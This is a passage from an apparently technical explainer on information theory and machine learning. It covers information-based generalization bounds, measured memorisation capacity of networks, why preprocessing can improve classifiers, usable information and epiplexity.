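The improvement is large for a lookup table that stores 50,000 random black-and-white pictures of 784 pixels with random labels from ten classes. The table contains about 772 bits about each training example, so the bound on the gap is more than 1,600 percentage points. At the output, training and new pictures differ only in how often the answer matches the label, which is always for training pictures and 10% of the time for new ones. The divergence at the output is 3.32 bits, which gives a bound of 107 points,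 compared with a true gap of 90. However, calculating this divergence requires knowing how the network's outputs relate to the labels on new data, which is nearly the same as knowing the gap.

Contraction coefficients give a version that does not require this knowledge. If the layers add noise, layer k passes on at most a fraction η_k of the divergence between the inputs. The label skips the layers and goes directly into the loss, so its share does not shrink:

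gap ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² [η₁η₂…η_L I(X_i;W|Y_i) + I(Y_i;W)]).

If the label term accounts for a fifth of the information, the bound can't fall below √0.2, or 45%, of its original value, however many noisy layers the network has.

In practice, the layers usually reduce the bound by a negligible amount. Deterministic layers do not reduce it at all, and neither do dropout layers after training, when dropout is normally turned off. If dropout stays on at a rate of 0.5, ten layers of ten neurons each reduce the bound by at most 0.5%, and with a hundred neurons per layer the reduction is far too small to measure.

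Removing layers without noise can have just as little effect. He and colleagues work out their bound for a linear network that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. At layer k it is

2 √(r_k (ln(n/(n−1)) − 1/n) + d/n),

where d is the number of inputs and r_k is the average number of independent directions that remain after k layers. The factor multiplying r_k is only about 1/(2n²). With 100 examples, reducing the directions from d to one therefore lowers the bound by at most about 0.25%, and with larger samples by even less.

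Dropout on the input pixels limits what reaches the weights during training. He et al. prove that the information about an example falls to zero as the dropout rate approaches 1. Dropout limits this information less when training changes the missing pixels more often. At a rate of 0.5 with a new random choice in every epoch, only about 0.1% of a picture's pixels remain hidden after ten epochs.

### Deep, narrow networks

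The product of the layers' contraction coefficients shrinks as a network becomes deeper and narrower, which suggests that such networks should generalize better. Haiyun He and colleagues tested this with networks whose weights can take only a few values, so the number of weights limits how much information they can hold about the training examples. In a network with 10 inputs, a hidden layer of 30 neurons and 2 outputs, they split the hidden layer into two. The bound on generalization error was lowest when one of the new layers had a single neuron.

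They attribute this extreme result to their worst-case estimate, which assumes the weights hold as much information as possible. The original network has 360 weights, while one with hidden layers of 1 and 29 neurons has 97, so the estimate falls even without noise. In a real network, the information in the weights may rise or fall when the shape changes. He and colleagues proved a similar benefit of depth and narrowness for the Gibbs algorithm, but say that how broadly it applies "remains a question". A narrow layer can also raise the training loss, and then a smaller gap does not mean fewer errors.

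### How precise weights limit the layer outputs

The bounds so far connect the weights with the generalization gap. Achille and Soatto (2017) also connect the weights with the information that layers keep about new inputs. They multiply every weight by a random factor whose logarithm has variance α. A noisier weight takes fewer digits to specify, so they measure the information in a weight as −½ log₂ α bits plus a constant.

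The noise also affects the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron adds up many inputs that are uncorrelated, have a mean of zero and have similar variances. The variance that the noise causes in the sum is then e^α − 1 times the variance of the signal, and the output carries about

½ log₂(1 + 1/(e^α − 1)) bits

about the input. This is 3.3 bits for α = 0.01 and 2.3 bits for α = 0.04. Making the noise variance four times as large removes 1 bit from every weight and about 1 bit from every neuron's output. For a whole layer, the sum of these amounts limits I(X;T) plus the redundancy between neurons. In a deeper network, the data processing inequality then limits the last layer's information to that of the most restrictive layer before it.

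The result assumes that the sums are approximately Gaussian, which is reasonable when many inputs contribute and none dominates. It also assumes that the noise is independent for each weight and unknown to whoever reads the output. If training draws the noise once and the weights then stay fixed, the layer is deterministic again and I(X;T) can be infinite. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) therefore use the term "effective information" for the part of a layer's information that remains after small changes to the weights.

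Their measure also differs from I(S;W) because it counts the bits needed to write the weights down precisely, whether or not that precision came from the data. I(S;W) is zero for any untrained network, even one with an invertible first layer, whose weights take many bits to write down precisely.

### Measured storage per parameter

Researchers have also measured how much a network can memorise by training it on random data with no rule to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens (the units of text these models process). Each token had 2,048 equally likely values, so each sequence had 704 bits of entropy. They calculated the amount memorised by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the sequence with the trained model's predictions from this entropy.

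As the datasets grew, the total rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore store about 5,000 sequences. Gradient descent may not find the best way to store them, so Morris and colleagues regard the measured bits per parameter as a lower bound on capacity. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The extra digits also depend on the sample and may add to I(S;W), but they store little that the network's predictions can reproduce.

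Two studies found lower figures for other networks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to give randomly assigned answers to many short equations. Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, trained a vision model on 819,200 artificial pictures of coloured shapes, randomly labelled with 1,000 classes, and a forecasting model on random numbers.

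| Measurement | What the network had to reproduce | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every token in a random sequence | 0.1 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer per equation | Varied with layer width | 0.785 |
| Cheng, vision | One random label per picture | 5.47 million | 1.0 |
| Cheng, forecasting | Random numbers, approximately | 2.26 million | 1.7 |

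The measurements in the table count different things, so they don't show that language models store information three or four times as efficiently as vision models. For the language models, the data to memorise are the sequences themselves. Song and Ye and the vision experiment count only the labels, which corresponds to I(Y*;W|X*). The network also has to distinguish the inputs from one another to give the right answer, but the total leaves out whatever its weights store for this purpose. For the forecasting model, Cheng converted the remaining prediction error into bits, using a formula for the number of bits needed to describe a random number to a given accuracy.

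The procedures differ as well. Morris and colleagues varied the dataset size to find the maximum and trained for a million steps. Cheng used one dataset for each model and trained the forecasting model for only about 2,000 steps. Song and Ye's figure is the slope of a line fitted across models of different sizes, and the line adds a constant 625 bits for every model.

These capacities also do not measure how much a network memorises when its training data contain patterns it can learn. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with real text and separated what a model had learned about text in general from what it had stored about its own dataset. Once a dataset exceeded the model's capacity, the model relied more on general patterns and stored less about individual sequences. With large datasets, the models could complete training sequences from their first 32 tokens about as often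 as they could complete sequences they had never processed, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of memorisation.

The observer in the conditional bound has to recognise training sequences, and this also became harder as the training set grew. Morris and colleagues tried to identify training sequences by their low loss and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million sequences and 0.55 after training on 171 million.

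A network may also learn the rule even if it has room to memorise the training examples. In their main experiments, Song and Ye trained networks on half of all possible equations for division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, random answers to these 6,328 equations would contain about 43,000 bits, which they estimated would fit into 55,000 parameters. Networks somewhat larger than the estimated minimum still learned to answer new equations as soon as they had learned the training equations. Memorisation consistently came first only in considerably larger networks. Song and Ye found that the change happened near the size at which memorising random answers became as fast as learning the rule, though typically at a size about 32% smaller.

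## Why processing the input can still improve a classifier

Engineers often remove noise from a photograph, or convert it into a short list of numbers with a pretrained encoder, before classifying it. Neither step can add information about the label or lower the Bayes error, yet real classifiers often make fewer errors on the processed photographs. A real classifier has to learn how its input relates to the label from a limited sample and with limited computing power, and processing can make that relationship easier to learn.

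### Two Gaussian classes and a projection

Turgeman and Tirer analyse a problem simple enough for them to calculate the error rate. The inputs are lists of d numbers, and the two classes are equally common. Each class forms a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres of the clouds are at μ and −μ, and their squared separation is

ρ = ‖μ‖²/σ².

The best classifier assigns each input to the nearer centre. Its error rate, the Bayes error, is Q(√ρ), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x.

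In practice, the centres are unknown, so the classifier in this analysis estimates each one by averaging N training examples from that class. It then assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer. This classifier has the right form for the problem, and its error approaches the Bayes error as N grows.

The processing step projects the input from d dimensions onto k perpendicular directions, one of which is the line through the two centres. The discarded directions contain only noise, so the projection is a sufficient statistic and loses no information about the label.

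To find the error rate, Turgeman and Tirer write the classifier's decision as a sum of d independent terms, one per dimension, and approximate the sum by a Gaussian variable. This gives

error ≈ Q(√ρ / √(1 + (d/(2ρ) + 1)/N + d/(4ρN²))).

The projection leaves ρ unchanged and replaces d with k. When k is below d, this makes the denominator smaller, so the approximated error falls for every finite N and every ρ above zero.

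Suppose the inputs have 2,000 dimensions, with a squared separation of 2.25 and 1,000 training examples per class. The error rate is 10.6% on the raw inputs and 8.8% after a projection to 1,000 dimensions. In both cases, the Bayes error is 6.7% and the input carries 0.76 bits about the label. The projection removes nearly half of the avoidable errors without adding information.

The improvement comes entirely from better estimates of the two centres. An average of N examples has an expected squared error of σ²/N in each dimension, or σ²d/N in total. With σ = 1, the total is 2 before the projection and 1 after it. These errors tilt the line that joins the two averages. The squared distance between the true centres is 9, and the estimation errors add about 4 in random directions before the projection but only 2 after it, so the tilt falls from about 34 degrees to 25 degrees. A tilt of α has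 the same effect as multiplying the separation √ρ by cos α. At 34 degrees, the separation falls from 1.5 to about 1.25, and Q(1.25) is the 10.6% from the formula.

### Small and large samples

The table applies the formula to the same problem with other sample sizes.

| Training examples per class | Error on raw inputs | Error after projection | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.4% | 38.1% | 8% |
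| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 22% |
| 250 | 18.4% | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 6.72% | 6.70% | 0.3% |

Without any training examples, both classifiers guess and are wrong half of the time. With an unlimited number, both reach the Bayes error, which no processing can lower. The gain is largest in between. For large samples, it shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows with the number of discarded dimensions. (Turgeman and Tirer's own formula for the large-sample gain is 50% too high for balanced samples because of a sign error in the derivation.)

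They also prove that the largest possible gain increases as the classes become more separated, which they find counterintuitive. At a squared separation of 0.56, the reduction never exceeds about 10%, compared with 25% at 2.25. This is probably because most errors are unavoidable when the classes overlap heavily, so processing can remove only a small share of them. With large samples, the gain is instead smaller for well-separated classes, because there is little left to improve.

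The theorem concerns approximate error rates. The bound on the approximation error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, so for large samples the approximation error could exceed the gain. But in simulations with 2,000 dimensions, the measured gains closely matched the formula. The simulated gains were larger when one class was two or four times as common as the other in the training sample. For such imbalanced samples, Turgeman and Tirer prove a gain when the squared separation is at most 1 and the sample is not too small.

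### What the projection has to know

Choosing the projection requires knowing the line through the two centres, which is most of what the classifier has to learn. If the projection kept only this direction, the classifier would only need to find a threshold and decide which side belongs to which class, and with 1,000 examples per class its error would be almost exactly 6.7%. Turgeman and Tirer keep many directions because their approximation needs a large k.

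A learner can find the line without labels. The average of xxᵀ over many unlabelled inputs approaches the matrix

σ²I + μμᵀ.

Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points along μ. In the example, the inputs have a mean square of 3.25 along this direction and 1 along every perpendicular one, so the learner looks for the direction in which the inputs vary most. The projection's other k − 1 directions can be any that are perpendicular to μ.

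Turgeman and Tirer repeated their simulations with projections learned from 50,000 unlabelled inputs and found the same pattern. With 5 million, the gains were closer to the theoretical ones. A standard result on large random matrices implies that 50,000 unlabelled inputs should locate the line to within about 9 degrees at a squared separation of 2.25, whereas the 2,000 labelled examples alone leave it 34 degrees off. Labels are still needed to determine which end of the line belongs to which class.

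The projection therefore adds no information in the forward chain. The additional information enters through the training chain, where the sample S includes both labelled and unlabelled inputs, so the data processing inequality still holds there.

The projection followed by the nearest-average rule is itself a classifier of raw inputs, so the theorem compares two ways of training a classifier on the same inputs, one of which uses additional knowledge. A learner that made the best possible use of the raw inputs, the labels and the unlabelled data would gain nothing from a separate processing step.

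### Denoising and encoding photographs

Turgeman and Tirer also tested processing on real pictures with deep networks. In one experiment, they added Gaussian noise to all the CIFAR-10 training and test pictures. They trained one ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the noisy pictures and another on pictures that a separate network had denoised. They trained each classifier six times at each sample size.

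The other experiment used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. An encoder turned each noisy picture into 256 numbers, and a small network classified those numbers. The comparison was a ResNet50, a larger image classifier, trained directly on the noisy pictures. The table gives results for the weaker of the two noise levels in each experiment.

| Data and processing | Labelled training pictures | Error on noisy pictures | Error after processing | Relative reduction |
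|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, denoised | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 5% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% | 39% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 20,000 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 30% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoded | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% | 9% |

Processing reduced the error at every sample size. As in the Gaussian problem, the gain was small when labels were plentiful. Stronger noise again lowered the largest gain, from 18% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and from 40% to 29% on Mini-ImageNet.

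There is weaker evidence that the gain also shrinks for very small samples. On CIFAR-10 the gain rose from 11% at 1,000 labels to 18% at 5,000, but on Mini-ImageNet it was already near its maximum at 5,000 labels, the smallest number tested. The gain must still be zero when there are no labels, because every classifier is then guessing. For very large samples, denoising could even become harmful, because it can erase faint details that help identify the object and that a classifier with unlimited examples could have learned to use.

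The processing steps had learned from data that the comparison classifiers never received. The denoiser had trained on 15,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures outside the classifier's training set, so it added information about what photographs look like without noise. The Mini-ImageNet encoder had trained on all the noisy pictures without their labels, even when the classifier had only 5,000 labelled ones.

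Clean pictures turned out not to be essential. Turgeman and Tirer trained another denoiser on noisy pictures alone and obtained similar results. Their method relies on Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates a denoiser's squared error without the clean original:

‖z(x) − x‖² − dσ² + 2σ² Σ ∂z_i/∂x_i.

Here x is the noisy picture, z(x) is the denoised picture and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the denoiser changes nothing, the first term is zero and the sum is d, so the estimate is dσ², which matches the expected squared error of the noisy picture. This method still requires additional pictures and a known noise level.

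The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of processing from the effect of more data. The Mini-ImageNet comparison also changes the type of network, since the encoder is a vision transformer and the ResNet50 is convolutional. The results do support the practical value of unlabelled pictures when labels are scarce.

### Usable information

Processing can also help when data are unlimited, if the classifier cannot carry out the necessary computation itself. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for this situation. Let V be the class of predictors that someone is able to use. The usable information is

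I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V can reach with the input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Under other restrictions it becomes R², the measure that Spiridonov and colleagues used for the recoverability of layer inputs.

Processing an input can increase the usable information it carries about the label. Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits, and the label records whether they differ. The mutual information between X and the label is 1 bit. If the predictor must be a logistic regression on the two bits, the best one gives both labels a probability of one half for every input, so the usable information is zero. A processing step that computes whether the bits differ raises the usable information to 1 bit and leaves the mutual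 information unchanged.

Encryption is a more practical example. Suppose someone encrypts every picture of a digit with the same secret 128-bit key. Encryption is invertible, so each encrypted picture still carries all 3.32 bits of information about the label. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover this information without the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys until one produced recognisable pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on the encrypted pictures would do little better than chance, so the usable information is close to zero. If a classifier trained on the decrypted pictures has an average loss of 0.1 bits, at least 3.2 bits are usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses decryption as an example of a step that increases usable information.

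If the key is instead random, as long as the picture and used only once, the encrypted picture is independent of the original. It carries no information about the digit, so even unlimited computing power would not help. Decryption works only because the key supplies the missing information, and the Markov chain has to include the key as a second input. Low usable information alone is not enough to tell which of the two situations applies.

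*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but little usable information about it. Later layers of a network can make the label information usable for a simple final classifier.

However, usable information does not explain the gain in the Gaussian problem. The best classifier there is linear, so if V contains all linear classifiers with probabilistic outputs, all 0.76 bits are already usable before the projection. Usable information is defined by the best predictor in V, but a learner must find a good one from 1,000 examples per class. Processing can therefore help in two separate ways, by reducing the number of examples needed to find a good predictor and by making a good predictor simple enough to belong to V.

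### Epiplexity and information from computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. They consider programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset and can also generate datasets, all within a time limit T. Among these programs, let P* be the one that minimises

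(length of the program P in bits) + E[log₂(1/P(data))].

The second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the help of the program. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a time-limited observer can find. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy of the data, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes their distribution. Both quantities are small for a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for a set of small, computer-generated greyscale pictures and found that over 99% of the information was random, mostly in the exact values of pixels.

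Computation can increase time-bounded entropy. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator turns 128 random bits into a million bits that no feasible program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for programs whose running time grows polynomially, assuming that such generators exist, which nobody has proved. The generator's output still has almost no epiplexity, because a time-limited observer finds no structure in it.

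Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to study how structure is created. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that repeatedly updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained transformers of 30 shapes to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state after 48 updates. They measured the information in a test set with 100 million tokens of output.

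| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Flipped if at least one neighbour is 1, otherwise unchanged | Medium | High |

The starting row determines the final row under all three rules, so the Shannon entropy of the output given the input is always zero. Rule 15 is easy to predict because 48 updates only shift the row by 48 cells. The models made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. They kept improving on rule 54 as training continued. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that recognises these patterns can predict part of the result without simulating every update.

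Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity for pictures, and found it was higher when the pictures were encoded as sequences of learned symbols instead of pixel values. For a trillion tokens and a very large computing budget, their formula gives about 5 billion bits for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and 14 billion for pictures encoded as 32 by 32 symbols. They suggest that the encoding lets a model learn mainly larger-scale structure. But the comparison holds the number of tokens fixed, not the number of pictures, so it does not show that encoding a given picture adds structure to it.

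### Why the theorem still holds

None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, which limits the mutual information between a processed signal and its source. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy describe how a time-limited program can best encode the data, without reference to a source. If the starting row of an automaton encoded a message, the final row could not contain more information about the message than the starting row did, whatever rule the automaton followed.

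Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. Its weights take up megabytes, although a short program can state the rules and the training method. In Shannon's terms there was nothing to learn, because the rules already determine the best move in every position, so the best move has zero entropy once the rules are known. The inequality holds, but it doesn't measure how much work it takes to find good moves.

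A version of the inequality also holds for time-limited observers if we account for the length and running time of the processing program. An observer with the raw input and enough extra time to run that program can process the input first and then use the best program for the processed input. The number of extra bits needed to describe the labels from the raw input, rather than the processed input, is therefore at most the length of the processing program plus a small constant. For the encrypted digits, the processing program consists of a decryption routine and a 128-bit key. The advantage of the decrypted pictures is that someone else has already supplied this program and run it.

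A critic may therefore object to the claim that computation creates information, because the quantity that grows is a new one that might less confusingly be called "difficulty" or "structure". Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographers have long used computational versions of entropy, and they consider their main addition to be separating structure from apparent randomness. They also criticise the measure of Xu and colleagues for restricting only the use of a predictor and not the time needed to find one, whereas their own time limit covers both.

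Epiplexity also depends on the observer, and more computing power can reduce the amount of structure it measures in the same data. In another experiment with rule 54, models with enough computing power could simulate the automaton a few updates at a time. The best description of the data was then a short simulation program, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Estimates of epiplexity are also uncertain. The simpler of two estimation methods, which closely resembles the prequential regret of Yang and colleagues, typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one, although the two rank datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least logarithmically with length.

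Epiplexity's most important limitation for a classifier is that it does not take labels into account. Much of the structure in a dataset can be unrelated to the task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, and after further training those models were better at judging which side was ahead, but they were no better at solving chess puzzles.
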